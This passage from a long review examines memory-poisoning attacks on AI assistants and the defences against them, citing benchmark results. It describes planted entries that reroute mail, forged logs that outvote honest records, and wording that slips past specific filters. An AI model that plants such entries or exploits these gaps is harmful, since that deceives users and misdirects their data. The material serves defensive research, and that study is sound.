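The model has no information about Maria, but it has learned a good deal about messages like the one that gave her new address. Its training data included many accounts of criminals who email a company to change a supplier's payment details. The model has also learned that colleagues usually share an email domain and that hardly anyone needs a copy of every message sent to a client. This knowledge is about kinds of claims, so it applies even to people who don't appear in the training data.

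An invented example shows how much this knowledge can help. Suppose an assistant receives 1,000 new entries, of which 20 are planted. Fifty of the 1,000 change somebody's payment details, and ten of those are planted. A judge that refuses every change of payment details stops half of the planted entries, but also refuses 40 of the 980 true ones, about 4%. To stop as many planted entries by refusing at random, the judge would have to refuse half of the true ones too.

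However, the judge cannot distinguish the ten false payment changes from the 40 true ones, and it accepts the ten planted entries on other subjects. Attackers who know this can choose a less suspicious subject, though a false entry about the user's dentist is usually less useful to them than one about a bank account.

Knowledge of what is typical helps most when a claim would be strange for anyone. If a planted entry states that the user takes 12 grams of paracetamol a day, the model can flag it without knowing anything about the user, because the usual adult maximum is 4 grams. But an attacker can often choose an ordinary value. In Karunanidhi's test, for example, the false playlist count was as plausible as the true one.

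### The language model judge in MemPoison

A defence can apply this kind of knowledge by asking a language model whether an entry is safe to store. Gao and colleagues included such a judge in MemPoison, a benchmark of planted memory entries. The judge runs on Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, and checks for suspicious instructions, unsafe changes to procedures, hidden rerouting of messages, and tampering with passwords or server addresses. For each new entry, it returns a risk score, a decision and a short reason. It does not have access to the user's later requests.

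The table compares the judge with PromptGuard, a small classifier from Meta that detects attempts to give a model hidden commands. The figures are attack success rates.

| | Single entry | Fragments | Dormant entry | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 45.37% | 51.73% | 76.72% | 62.55% |
| PromptGuard | 12.57% | 30.38% | 35.11% | 27.65% |
| Language model judge | 12.11% | 22.42% | 19.23% | 17.84% |

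The judge stopped nearly three quarters of the single-entry attacks that would otherwise have worked. The consistency check did better on these but worse on dormant entries. That would fit how the two methods work, since an instruction to copy an outsider on the monthly report may not contradict anything in the store, but the judge can still flag it because it resembles a familiar kind of fraud.

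Plausibility alone cannot explain these results, because the judge also received a label for the entry's source and a shortened summary of the store. The label may matter a great deal, since 746 of the 1,227 planted cases arrive through tool results or other agents rather than from the user. The summary lets the judge notice contradictions, as the consistency check does.

PromptGuard checks text for signs of manipulation, yet it did almost as well as the judge on single entries. Much of the success on those entries may therefore come from suspicious wording. Plain false statements, like those in Karunanidhi's test, contain less of it. Only 277 of the MemPoison cases attack a fact, while 661 attack a preference and the rest attack instructions or the state of a task.

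Without an attack, accuracy was 93.81% with the judge and 94.40% with no defence. Gao and colleagues mention exempting background entries only for the consistency check and the novelty filter. Another filter, which rejected statistically unusual text, cut accuracy to 61.28%, so it evidently blocked background entries that the agents needed. If the judge also screened background entries, it let nearly all the necessary ones through. These runs contained no true updates, such as a supplier's real change of bank, which are the entries that a judge trained on stories of fraud is most likely to reject.

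### What a judge withholds when nobody is attacking

Bhowmik's *The Price of Safety* (September 2026) measures the drawbacks of memory defences in ordinary use. Bhowmik ran Mem0 on shortened versions of five LoCoMo conversations, with no planted entries. Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite extracted entries, answered questions and ran the defences that needed a language model. Of the 255 questions, 55 asked about things the conversations did not support, so the correct response was to decline. A model from another company graded the answers to the other 200. Bhowmik ran every condition three times.

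The study compared four defences:

- A text filter looked for eight patterns typical of injected commands. It never blocked anything.
- A provenance check blocked turns that did not come from the user. It could not fire, because LoCoMo doesn't record where a turn came from and the system treated every turn as the user's.
- A write-time judge read each turn, with the speaker's name, and classed it as benign or suspicious. It blocked 9 of 2,250 turns (0.4%), the same three in each run.
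- A read-time judge examined each of the ten entries retrieved for a question and decided whether to trust or drop it. It saw neither the question nor the turn that the entry came from, and its instructions warned that some entries might be planted.

The read-time judge comes closest to a pure test of plausibility, since it was given one short entry and nothing else. It dropped 169 of the 7,650 entries it judged, or 2.2%. This affected 14.9% of questions, because the judge made ten decisions for each. The judge also repeated its mistakes, since it could drop the same entry again whenever a later question retrieved it. Each dropped entry was dropped 2.4 times on average.

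None of these entries came from an attacker, but some might still have deserved distrust. Bhowmik had an outside annotator examine 50 of the dropped entries without seeing how the answers turned out. The entry's content justified dropping it in only two cases (4%, 95% confidence interval 0.5% to 13.7%). The annotator had marked four entries as unsure, including these two, and Bhowmik then decided all four. Of the other 48 entries, 26 were relevant to the question and 22 were not.

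Even so, accuracy rose by only 0.6 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.6 to +3.8. By majority vote across the three runs, four questions went from right to wrong and six from wrong to right. The audit helps explain why accuracy changed so little. Of the 26 cases where the judge dropped a relevant entry, there were only 3 where the undefended system answered correctly and the defended one failed. In the rest, other retrieved entries may have been enough, or the system may have been wrong even with the dropped entry.

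False alarms can also do much more visible harm. Bhowmik cites an earlier test on AgentDojo, a benchmark for attacks on agents, in which GPT-4o completed 69.0% of tasks when there was no attack. False alarms from a detector of injected commands cut that share to 41.5%.

The read-time judge added 3.0% to the number of tokens the system processed, and the write-time judge added 1.5%. All four defences together added 4.5% and had no detectable effect on accuracy beyond that of the write-time judge alone. Accuracy rose by 4.7 points with the write-time judge, but Bhowmik does not count this as a benefit because blocking one turn changes what Mem0 extracts from later turns, so the comparison involved different stores. Accuracy in one conversation changed by 9 points with the provenance check, even though that check blocked nothing.

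An earlier version of the study reported that the read-time judge reduced accuracy by 4.4 points, but the judged condition used a different answering model from the baseline. A new comparison showed that the change of model accounted for 2.9 of those points, and the remaining 1.5 could have been chance.

The experiment tested only minimal versions of published ideas for defences, all with one small, inexpensive model. A more capable judge might drop fewer true entries. The experiment covered only five conversations, and the confidence intervals around the accuracy changes extended 2.4 to 4.6 points either side, so it could easily have missed a loss of one or two points. It also included no attacks, so it did not measure how many planted entries the judge would catch.

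The false-alarm rate alone still limits such a judge's usefulness if attacks are rare. Suppose that 10 of every 10,000 retrieved entries are planted and the judge catches them all. At a false-alarm rate of 2.2%, it also flags about 220 true entries. A system that silently removes every flagged entry would therefore delete about 22 of the user's own facts for each planted one.

Bhowmik suggests giving the read-time judge the question and the conversation turn behind each entry, but did not test this. The write-time judge, which saw whole turns, raised an alarm less than a fifth as often as the read-time judge. The two judges also had different instructions, so the extra context may not explain the difference. For Maria's planted address, the original turn would be the email that announced it. That turn would show that the address came from outside, but so would an email Maria had sent herself.

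## Comparing past experiences, and agreement supplied by the attacker

Assistants that carry out tasks can also save records of how they did them, such as the steps they took to complete an expense claim. These records repeat each other much more than personal facts do, so a system can look for one that differs from the rest. The main defence of this kind is *A-MemGuard* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025), designed for agents that learn from experience. It works when genuine records of similar tasks outnumber planted ones. For a personal fact there are often no comparable genuine records, and a determined attacker can plant enough entries to form the majority.

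### How A-MemGuard works

A harmful entry can look harmless by itself. Advice to deal with urgent-looking emails first is reasonable until one of them is a phishing email. Wei and colleagues cite a benchmark in which language model detectors missed 66% of poisoned entries. A-MemGuard therefore examines what each entry would lead the agent to do with the current request:

1. The system retrieves several related memories, four by default.
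2. For each memory separately, the model infers a response to the request. It then writes the reasoning as a chain of things and the relations between them, called a reasoning path.
3. A judge model reads all the paths, works out the plan that most of them support, and marks each path as consistent or inconsistent with that plan.
4. The system withholds the memories behind the inconsistent paths, and the agent plans its action from the rest.
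5. The system saves each rejected path as a "lesson" in a separate store. If the agent's plan later resembles a lesson, the model must reconsider it, with a warning that the approach has failed before.

The lessons are meant to stop errors from reinforcing themselves. An agent that acts on a false entry usually saves the result as a new record, which then looks like a precedent for doing the same thing.

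In one of the team's examples, an agent has to say which of several things is essential to societal security. Two of the four retrieved memories support "identity". The judge rejects a planted memory that contains an instruction to encode the answer. It also rejects a genuine memory about sovereignty as irrelevant, so the agent answers from the two that support "identity".

The judge's instructions mention safety as well as consistency, so the method isn't purely a comparison. But the comparison seems to provide most of the protection. In a test on health records, removing the mention of safety raised attack success only from 36% to 38%, while removing both the comparison and the lessons raised it to 71%.

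Wei and colleagues also tried replacing the judge with the distance measures that clustering filters use. When they flagged paths whose embeddings lay far from the average, at least 72% of attacks still succeeded. With DBSCAN, accuracy was about 40% at the settings that kept out every planted record.

### Attack reductions and costs

The team tested A-MemGuard on one agent that answers questions about electronic health records and another that answers general-knowledge questions from the StrategyQA benchmark. In both cases, the attacker wrote records directly into memory. The table shows end-to-end attack success, and accuracy on ordinary requests, for two models and two retrieval methods (DPR and REALM).

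| Agent, model and retrieval method | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, A-MemGuard | Accuracy, no defence | Accuracy, A-MemGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health records, GPT-4o-mini, DPR | 100.0% | 36.2% | 83.0% | 71.3% |
| Health records, GPT-4o-mini, REALM | 100.0% | 12.8% | 76.6% | 75.1% |
| Health records, Llama 8B, DPR | 100.0% | 36.2% | 62.5% | 63.8% |
| Health records, Llama 8B, REALM | 100.0% | 6.4% | 48.9% | 39.2% |
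| StrategyQA, GPT-4o-mini, DPR | 36.0% | 23.3% | 63.0% | 76.7% |
| StrategyQA, GPT-4o-mini, REALM | 28.2% | 18.0% | 71.1% | 77.3% |
| StrategyQA, Llama 8B, DPR | 48.1% | 42.9% | 51.9% | 66.0% |
| StrategyQA, Llama 8B, REALM | 53.8% | 34.4% | 59.5% | 54.2% |

The paper's headline claim, a reduction of over 95% in attack success rate, holds for the health-record agent at the retrieval stage, where the rate fell from 100% to about 2% or less. End to end, the reduction was between 64% and 94% for health records and between 11% and 36% for StrategyQA. The end-to-end attack success rates are often much higher than those at retrieval, so they may count some ordinary mistakes as successful attacks. Changes in accuracy ranged from a loss of 12 percentage points to a gain of 14, so the "minimal utility cost" in the abstract doesn't describe every configuration.

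Wei and colleagues also tested an attacker who could only talk to the agent, using multiple-choice questions and nine target words. Average attack success fell from 67% to 26% with GPT-4o-mini and from 63% to 23% with Llama. The results varied by word. For "patient", the attack on GPT-4o-mini still succeeded 70% of the time, down from 80%.

The defence roughly doubled token use on the health-record benchmark, from about 3,600 to 7,800. *MEMSAD* (2026) points out that a check after retrieval has to run again for every request, and that its overhead grows with the number of entries retrieved.

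In *ExpGuard*, Chen, Pan and colleagues (2026) compared A-MemGuard with their own defence on three newer agent benchmarks. One of their attacks, adapted from MemoryGraft, plants records of tasks that appear to have gone well. A-MemGuard reduced the attack's success rate from 50–68% to 11–20%, and the share of legitimate tasks the agent completed rose from at most 37% to at least 62%. ExpGuard did somewhat better, but the results confirm that comparing experiences can work outside the original A-MemGuard paper's tests.

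### Why records of tasks can be compared

Suppose a hospital's agent is often asked how many patients received a particular drug. Whichever drug it is, the agent looks up the drug's code, selects the matching prescriptions and counts the patients. A planted record of such a request would stand out if it added a step to delete the prescriptions, even if nobody had asked about that drug before.

More memories make the comparison more reliable. When Wei and colleagues increased the number of retrieved memories in the health-record test from two to eight, attack success fell from 42% to 4% and accuracy rose from 47% to 66%. The extra memories helped because they described similar work.

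The team also extracted relations from harmless and malicious records in 17 kinds of agent scenario, and found that the two groups shared less than 1% of their relations on average. This shows that the groups differ, but not that the harmless records agree with each other. Two sets of harmless records about different customers or files might also share few exact relations.

### Facts have no comparable paths

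Torres and colleagues argue that A-MemGuard is "inapplicable to fact-based memory systems" because these contain no comparable reasoning paths. They distinguish conversational agents, which remember facts about their users, from action-planning agents, which remember how to perform tasks. A personal assistant needs both kinds of memory, so the objection applies to only part of its memory.

Strictly speaking, A-MemGuard can derive a path from a fact, because the model writes the path itself. The difficulty is that paths from different facts describe different things. In the earlier store of eight entries, a request to email Maria the draft contract brings up these four, which might produce the following paths:

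- The planted address: draft contract → goes to → maria@northgate.example
- Maria's role: Maria → runs → Lisbon project
- The deadline: draft contract → is due on → 14 May
- The signature: email → ends with → "Best, Ana"

The judge would probably combine these into one plan to send Maria the contract for the Lisbon project by 14 May and sign the email "Best, Ana". The planted address fits that plan as well as the true one would, so the judge has no reason to reject it. A stricter judge might reject every path that no other path supports, but it would then withhold all four entries. Retrieving the other four entries would not help, because none concerns Maria's address.

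A wrong rejection could also have lasting effects. If the judge withheld Maria's true address, the system would save the path that leads to it as a lesson. The next time the agent planned to write to that address, the system would warn it not to.

Pan, Shao and colleagues (2026) come close to testing the objection in *MemForm*. In their benchmark, an agent's memory is a policy of at most 120 words, which a model usually distils from several records. They adapted A-MemGuard to this design and had it skip the comparison when there was only one record, because one record cannot form a consensus. When they wrote a false policy straight into memory, the attack succeeded 31.7% of the time with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, both with and without A-MemGuard. The adapted defence did reduce attack success, from 56.8% to 21.4%, when the attacker changed only the order in which the agent learned from genuine records.

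### Habits, preferences and routines

Some personal entries do resemble repeated experience. Suppose an assistant has booked eight work trips, each time choosing a refundable ticket and charging the company card. An attacker plants a record of a ninth trip, supposedly booked through an outside agency that asked for a personal card. If the next booking request retrieves three genuine records and the planted one, the path through the agency differs from the other three, and A-MemGuard would probably withhold it.

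Repeated behaviour can also help check a stated preference. If the store records twenty vegetarian meals, an entry saying that the user's favourite restaurant is a steakhouse is worth checking. The same reasoning could protect entries about how long meetings usually last, where the weekly groceries come from, or who receives a monthly report.

This protection depends on the store keeping separate records. If the system has condensed the eight trips into "The user prefers refundable tickets", there is again only one entry, and so no majority. A write-time check could still use that entry as an anchor.

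Genuine changes of habit also look like attacks at first. Suppose the user's employer really starts using the agency. If the assistant retrieves four records, three must show the new way of booking for it to be the majority, so the check might withhold the first honest record, and the second would only produce a tie. The saved lessons could delay the change further. This is usually tolerable for a habit, because the user can correct the assistant and one booking made the old way does little harm.

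Routines can repeat facts that would otherwise appear only once. An assistant that pays the rent every month and records each payment will have twelve records of the landlord's account number after a year. A planted message with a new account number would contradict all twelve, but so would a real change of bank. The twelve records may also all come from a single message in which the landlord gave the number.

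### When forged records become the consensus

A-MemGuard's design assumes that most of the agent's memory is benign. *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own* (Karamchandani, Nagasubramaniam et al., 2026) examines an attacker who breaks that assumption by forging entries that imitate the agent's own logs. A forged entry might record that an earlier stage has already checked a batch of patient data, which makes checking it again look unnecessary. Later forgeries cite earlier ones as precedent, so the false history appears to grow.

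The researchers used three initial forgeries and ten rounds of additions. They ran 50 trials and counted an attack as successful only if the agent acted safely with a clean memory and unsafely with the forged one. The table shows attack success on GPT-4o-mini with no defence, with the version of A-MemGuard that uses fixed rules instead of a judge model, and with the team's own defence, SENTINEL.

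| Agent's task | No defence | A-MemGuard | SENTINEL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importing patient records | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Answering questions with a search tool | 52% | 46% | 6% |
| Shopping online | 48% | 38% | 0% |

A-MemGuard with a judge model, which was tested only on patient records, also failed every time. In the other two tasks, A-MemGuard's small improvements could be due to chance. The shopping result matters most for personal assistants because that agent reuses patterns in past preferences, the kind of memory that a consensus check ought to protect.

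Karamchandani and colleagues write that A-MemGuard works against attacks that inject few entries, such as MemoryGraft. They tested only the full attack, but Chen and colleagues' results with the adapted MemoryGraft support the claim. Pan and colleagues found a similar limit, with A-MemGuard reducing attack success only from 66.2% to 63.9% when about three of every four records were forgeries.

Once forgeries form the majority, A-MemGuard would also withhold the path based on honest records and save it as a lesson, because that path now departs from the consensus. None of these studies measured how often this happens.

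The attacker in the forged-log study could write directly to memory and mark entries as the agent's own verified work, which someone who only sends emails normally can't do. The clean comparison runs also started with an empty memory, so there were probably few or no honest records to contradict the forgeries. Honest records in a well-filled log would be harder to outvote, but a personal store is also effectively empty for any fact the user has never mentioned.

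Evidence outside memory limited the attack more than A-MemGuard did. The question-answering agent had two retrieved passages to decide from and the shopping agent had three product listings, but the agent importing patient records had no competing evidence. Karamchandani and colleagues suggest that the competing evidence is why the attack worked only about half the time on the first two agents.

### What SENTINEL looks for

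SENTINEL screens entries before they reach memory. Four simple layers check for suspicious words, assign a trust level based on the declared source, block sources below a set level, and look for further risky patterns. A final layer, the Reasoning Guard, examines entries that resemble an agent's logs and gives each a score between 0 and 1 on five signals:

- The entry is written like an internal log, but its declared source is external or unknown.
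- It claims more precedents than the store contains.
- It contains many stock phrases typical of the forgeries.
- It claims a perfect record over a large number of runs.
- It has the format of a log entry and opens in a way typical of the forgeries.

The system averages the five signals into a score and rejects an entry if the score exceeds 0.5, which takes at least three signals. The Reasoning Guard was responsible for the whole effect on patient records. The attack always succeeded without it and always failed when it was used alone.

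SENTINEL rejected none of 326 harmless log entries, so its true rate of false alarms could be as high as about 1%. However, the developers compiled the list of stock phrases from the templates of the same attack. When they tried a paraphrased version of the attack, written with knowledge of the patterns, the Reasoning Guard "did not provide significant protection".

The count of precedents is the most interesting signal for a memory store, because the system can check it against its own records. An entry that mentions the user's last twelve orders from a shop is suspicious if the memory store contains only two. The entry with Maria's new address contains no claim about stored records. It also doesn't look like a log entry, so the Reasoning Guard would not examine it.

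### How many entries make a majority

An attacker needs n + 1 planted entries to outnumber n honest entries on a subject. For Maria's address, the store usually holds either no honest entries or one. If it holds none, a single planted entry is unopposed. If it holds one, one planted entry produces a tie and two produce a majority.

A long history gives less protection than its length suggests, because the system compares only the entries it retrieves. If A-MemGuard retrieves four memories, three planted ones form a majority, even if the store also contains twelve genuine records of rent payments that rank lower. Retrieving eight memories raises the number needed for a majority to five.

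An attacker can easily add more entries when the assistant reads incoming mail. If each message independently reaches memory at GhostWriter's rate of 98%, two messages would both reach it about 96% of the time, and five would all reach it about 90% of the time.

Louck (2026), in *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning*, calls it manufactured corroboration when several untrusted entries create a false consensus. Suppose an email gives Maria's new address and a calendar invitation repeats it a week later. The attacker sent both, but a system that counts matching entries would now treat the address as better supported than almost anything else in the store.

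Requiring two supporting entries before an assistant may act on a fact would therefore make matters worse. The rule would block most genuine facts, including the true address that the user dictated once, while an attacker could satisfy it by sending a second message.

### Copies with a shared origin

Repetition can mislead a system even if the attacker sends only one message. The assistant might save a false address for Maria from an email, save it again from a reply that quotes the email, and then record that it sent the contract to that address. Louck describes how text from an untrusted web page can look like the agent's own note after the agent summarises it. A confidence score that rises with each mention would count these entries as several confirmations, although they all come from one email.

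Bara (2026), in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*, shows why the entries alone cannot settle how much confidence they deserve. Suppose each of two reports is correct with probability p = 0.7, both answers to the question are equally likely beforehand, and the reports agree. If one is a copy of the other, the probability that they are right is still 0.70. If they are independent, it is:

p² / (p² + (1 − p)²) = 0.49 / 0.58 ≈ 0.845

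The two reports read the same in both cases, so any rule that uses only their content and reliability must give the same probability in each case. That probability will be wrong by at least 0.07 in one of them.

Bara then measured the effect with a small language model that read memos about fictional companies and reported their revenue. Each memo contained some error of its own, and the model sometimes misread the memo. A method that treated every report as independent combined the reports into a range that should have contained the true revenue 95% of the time. The range contained it 94% of the time with one report and 93% of the time with 16 reports, each from a separate memo. With 32 reports from the same memo, the range was far too narrow and contained the true revenue only 26% of the time.

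Reading the same source again is not entirely useless, because it can correct a misreading. If σ² is the variance of the source's own error, ν² the variance of the reading error, and m the number of readings with independent reading errors, the variance of their average is:

σ² + ν²/m

More readings shrink only the second term. Bara found that the model's reading errors were also strongly correlated, at about 0.72, so further readings corrected less than this formula predicts. With the study's estimates and that correlation included, 32 readings reduce the typical error from about 87 to 79, where average revenue is 500. Treating the readings as independent would give an error of about 15. For Maria's address, the source is the false email, so rereading it can only confirm that the attacker wrote northgate.example.

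Removing similar entries doesn't solve the problem either. Bara tested a filter that grouped reports with similar wording and counted each group once. Rewording the same evidence changed the number of groups by 1.4 on average, while a fourfold change in the number of real sources changed it by only 0.04. Two people who independently report Maria's address may use the same sentence and be counted once, while an attacker can easily word two entries differently so that both are counted.

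Under Louck's rule, support counts only if it comes from at least two independent, trusted sources, such as a company's internal registry and a bank's confirmation. Applying the rule requires a reliable record of where each entry came from.

An attacker who plants many entries may also leave a pattern in how they arrived. *MemShield* (Deshmukh and Das) looks for retrieved entries that have the same writer, arrived close together or came from the same context. This check caught at least 93% of coordinated attacks in tests with two models, while a judge that read entries one at a time caught 31% with one model and none with the other. However, a single planted entry leaves no such pattern, and honest entries in a personal store often do, since a user planning a house move may add a dozen in one evening.

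## Evidence from outside the memory store

When a memory store records a fact only once, comparing its entries cannot show whether the fact is true, but there may be evidence elsewhere. The mail program records which account sent the message the fact came from, an address book or calendar may cover the same fact, and the user may know whether it is true.

### The sender of the message

An invented example shows how much the sender's account can change the odds that a message is true. Suppose that 90% of genuine messages about a new address come from an account that the contact has used before, while only 5% of attackers' messages do, because the attacker has broken into the account. If Maria's message comes from a familiar account, the likelihood ratio is 0.90/0.05 = 18, which raises the odds that it is true from 49:1 to 882:1. If it comes from an unfamiliar account, the ratio is 0.10/0.95,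 or about 0.11, and the odds fall to about 5:1.

This works even though the store has no second entry about Maria's address. But five in six messages from unfamiliar accounts would still be genuine, and a familiar sender may be the attacker. Torres and colleagues include employees, contractors and vendors among the possible attackers in their study. *MemSentry* (2026), a proposed screening system, gives full trust to verified insiders, half to verified outsiders and none to unverified outsiders. Verification only establishes who sent a message, so a message from a verified sender could still be false.

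The system must also save each entry's origin with it. Otherwise, as *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) points out, later checks can examine only the entry's wording. Summarising often removes the origin. In *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents*, Xu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) had six small open-weight models write memories from outside content without tracking sources. In scenarios adapted from AgentDojo, at least 95.8% of the memories presented outside text as the user's own history, an established workflow or something already confirmed. For example, if a web page recommended a workflow, the saved memory might describe it as the user's usual one.

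### AM-Sentry's checklist

AM-Sentry, the defence that Torres and colleagues built against their own GhostWriter attack, takes an entry's source into account. A language model scores each new entry on several criteria, and a fixed formula turns the scores into a decision. The only criterion in the most lenient of its three saving policies is whether the entry will be useful.

The middle policy calculates how dangerous an entry is:

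V = type × (1 − origin)

The type score is 1.0 for an instruction, 0.1 for contact information and 0 for a plain fact. The origin score runs from 1.0 for the user's own statements to 0 for an unknown source. The policy rejects an entry if V, which combines the two scores, is 0.6 or more. V is only 0.1 for contact information from an unknown source, and it is 0 for a plain fact from any source. A separate usefulness score also includes trust in the source, but an essential fact from an entirely untrusted source still passes that check. On GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini, this policy admitted at least 70% of the planted entries.

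The strictest policy uses seven criteria. It first rejects any entry that scores below 0.6 on vulnerability, where 1 means no potential for harm and 0 means that the entry could change the agent's behaviour. It then combines the other six:

F = 0.30 × (sensitivity + source) + 0.10 × (contradiction + instruction + verifiability + justification)

Each score runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better. The policy rejects an entry if F is below 0.4. Finally, a second model checks for signs that the entry manipulated the first model.

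Suppose the planted message about Maria comes from an unknown outside account, and the store has no address for her. The judge might score it as follows:

| Criterion | Weight | Score | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity (no sensitive data) | 0.30 | 1 | 0.30 |
| Source (trusted) | 0.30 | 0 | 0.00 |
| Contradiction (none) | 0.10 | 1 | 0.10 |
| Instruction (none) | 0.10 | 1 | 0.10 |
| Verifiability | 0.10 | 0 | 0.00 |
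| Justification (clear future use) | 0.10 | 1 | 0.10 |
| Total | | | 0.60 |

The entry earns full marks for contradiction because the store holds nothing that contradicts it. Even if the store held Maria's true address and the judge gave 0 for contradiction, the total would be 0.50 and the entry would still pass. A contradiction can change the decision only when the total would otherwise be between 0.4 and 0.5.

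The other criteria must therefore account for nearly all of the detection, and the vulnerability rule probably accounts for most of it. Torres and colleagues designed that rule to catch content that could redirect messages, a description that fits the planted address and Maria's real change of address equally well.

In tests with the politely worded version of GhostWriter, the strictest policy admitted an average of about 15% of planted entries across GPT-5.4-mini, DeepSeek and Gemini. With Llama 3.1 8B it admitted 77%, so how well the checklist works depends heavily on the model that fills it in.

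AM-Sentry can also screen entries at retrieval, dropping any that are irrelevant to the request, contain an instruction, contradict trusted information, or make an unverifiable claim from an untrusted outside source. Only the last test is likely to catch a false fact that appears only once in the store. With the strictest policy and this screen, end-to-end attack success averaged below 12% on the three stronger models and 20% on Llama, compared with about 60% without a defence.

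The defence reduced answer quality only slightly in ordinary use. With the A-Mem agent, a score for how closely answers matched the reference typically fell by 0.01 to 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. The test simulated an office week with genuine changes, such as extended deadlines, which MemPoison's attack-free runs lacked. An average over the whole week could still hide the loss of a few changed addresses. Torres and colleagues chose the weights by intuition and tested only attackers who did not know about the defence, but an attacker who knew the checklist could write entries that score well on it.

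### Ranking entries by source

A gentler approach keeps every entry but ranks those from less trusted sources lower. Gao and colleagues tested this in MemPoison by multiplying each entry's relevance to the request by a weight for its source:

- 1.0 for the true background entries
- 0.9 for summaries of an episode
- 0.7 for messages from the user
- 0.4 for tool results
- 0.3 for messages from other agents

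The agent received the three entries with the highest weighted scores. The table compares attack success without this weighting, with it, and with a combined defence that adds the consistency check and the novelty filter.

| | Single entry | Fragments | Dormant entry | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 45.37% | 51.73% | 76.72% | 62.55% |
| Source weighting | 43.70% | 17.04% | 71.79% | 52.42% |
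| Combined defence | 3.94% | 11.64% | 14.16% | 10.70% |

Source weighting hardly affected single-entry attacks but stopped about two thirds of the fragment attacks that would otherwise have worked. Gao and colleagues do not test why, but it is probably because a lower weight only changes how an entry ranks against other entries. Suppose a false address for Maria arrives through an email tool with a relevance of 0.6, which the weight reduces to 0.24. Her true address, a background entry, keeps its 0.6 and ranks first. If the remaining entries have a relevance of 0.2, the false address still ranks second, and the agent reads both. If the store has no true address, the false one ranks first.

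A fragment attack works only if several of the three entries the agent receives are planted. Suppose there are two fragments, each with a relevance of 0.4, which weighting reduces to 0.16. Two background entries with a relevance of 0.2 then rank above them, so the agent receives at most one fragment and the attack fails.

Most of the combined defence's success on single entries comes from the consistency check, which reached 4.77% on its own. For the first entry on a subject, only the novelty filter can help, and it rejects true new facts as readily as false ones.

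A heavier penalty for untrusted sources creates a different problem. Karunanidhi studied this in Aegis, which adds a source score to a similarity score. With the default setting, a trusted source could offset a similarity deficit of at most 0.175. The planted statements resembled the test questions so closely that their similarity advantage was 0.32, and the defence had no detectable effect.

Karunanidhi then raised the penalty on untrusted entries to 0.245, when similarity could add at most 0.45 to an entry's score. In a test where most of the untrusted content was harmless, accuracy rose from 32% to 70%. But in another test, where the correct answers came from untrusted sources, no entry containing an answer survived the ranking for any of the 120 questions, and accuracy was 4%.

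Much of what a personal assistant learns from email is in the same position. If Maria's address arrived in a message from outside, a penalty large enough to keep out a false address would also keep out the true one. Karunanidhi proposes reserving limited space for untrusted entries instead of lowering their scores, but has not built this. The reserved space would keep both Maria's true address and the planted one available.

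### Setting a trust threshold

Defences that reduce trust to a single number also need a cut-off. Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, showed that this cut-off can be far too strict or far too lenient. They protected a health-records agent, whose memory many users share, with a system that gave each new entry a trust score between 0 and 1. The attack tried to make the agent return one patient's data when asked about another.

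With GPT-4o-mini, the system rejected all 23 candidate entries, including harmless ones, so the memory stayed empty. With Gemini-2.0-Flash, it accepted 82 of 151 candidates, and 54 of those 82 were poisoned. Adjusting the threshold would not have helped with Gemini, because every accepted entry, poisoned or harmless, scored a perfect 1.0, and every rejected entry scored 0.40 or less. Sunil and colleagues conclude that the system worked as a "confidence filter", because it admitted any entry the model had high confidence in.

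Louck had a language model rate stored entries from 0 to 100 for maliciousness, blocked those scoring above a threshold, and varied that threshold. The attacks disguised the untrusted origin of their content, for example by having the agent summarise it. The test covered three models, with 81 attacks and 27 legitimate actions.

| Threshold for blocking | Successful attacks (of 81) | Legitimate actions allowed (of 27) |
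|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | none |
| 5 | 3 | 9 |
| 20 | 15 | 23 |
| 50 | 18 | 24 |
| 75 | 21 | all |
| 100 | 45 | all |

No setting both stopped the attacks and allowed ordinary use. The disguised entries and the legitimate ones both read as harmless, so their scores overlapped. The argument about a single entry predicts this result for a judge that sees only the text.

### Limiting what an entry can trigger

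Louck's own defence, called origin-bound authority, uses a monitor outside the language model to label every entry by the channel it arrived through, rather than scoring its content. The label determines what the entry may cause. Entries from the user or from an authenticated tool can support a consequential action, such as a payment or a change of settings, but text from web pages, documents and other outside sources cannot do so alone.

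The label survives summarising because the monitor keeps it in its own records, not in the text. When the agent condenses an outside message into a note, the note inherits the label of its least trusted source. Likewise, a trusted tool's output counts as untrusted if the tool receives untrusted input. Rewording an entry therefore cannot make it more trusted. That requires either support from at least two independent trusted sources or a single-use authorisation from the user for that exact action.

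*MemLineage* (2026) describes an earlier design that records the source entries for each memory entry and refuses sensitive actions that depend on outside content. Louck argues that these links can get lost when the agent rewrites a text, and that the system then trusts the text by default. In Louck's tests, attacks that disguised their origin succeeded 47% of the time against a defence of this type and 68% with no defence. None succeeded against origin-bound authority in tests with eight models.

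Louck also checked the design mathematically, using a small model of the system with three memory slots, up to two sessions and a requirement of two trusted sources. A program examined all 3,270 states the model can reach and found none in which an untrusted entry triggered a consequential action without the required support or authorisation. A second check showed that no single step in the model leads from a permitted state to a forbidden one. Extending the result to stores of any size relies partly on an argument worked out by hand. The guarantee also assumes that the monitor labels every channel correctly.

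The design also worked on Mem0, even though Mem0 rewrites what it stores. Attacks succeeded in half of the 96 test runs without the defence and in none with it, while 95 of 96 legitimate actions went ahead in both cases. Louck then let the attacker take over trusted sources. One compromised source was not enough for an attack to succeed, but two independent ones raised the success rate to 67%. Requiring three sources reduced it to zero again.

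The monitor doesn't determine whether an entry is true. If an email supplies Maria's new address, the monitor labels the address untrusted, and the assistant cannot send the contract there without further support, whether or not Maria sent the email. The guarantee also doesn't cover the assistant's answers. If the user asks for Maria's address, the assistant may repeat a false one, ideally with a note about its source, and the user may copy it into an email by hand.

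The labels could also be wrong. If the monitor treats a prepared prompt, like those in the promotional links Microsoft found, as the user's own words, the planted text receives full authority.

### Looking the fact up elsewhere

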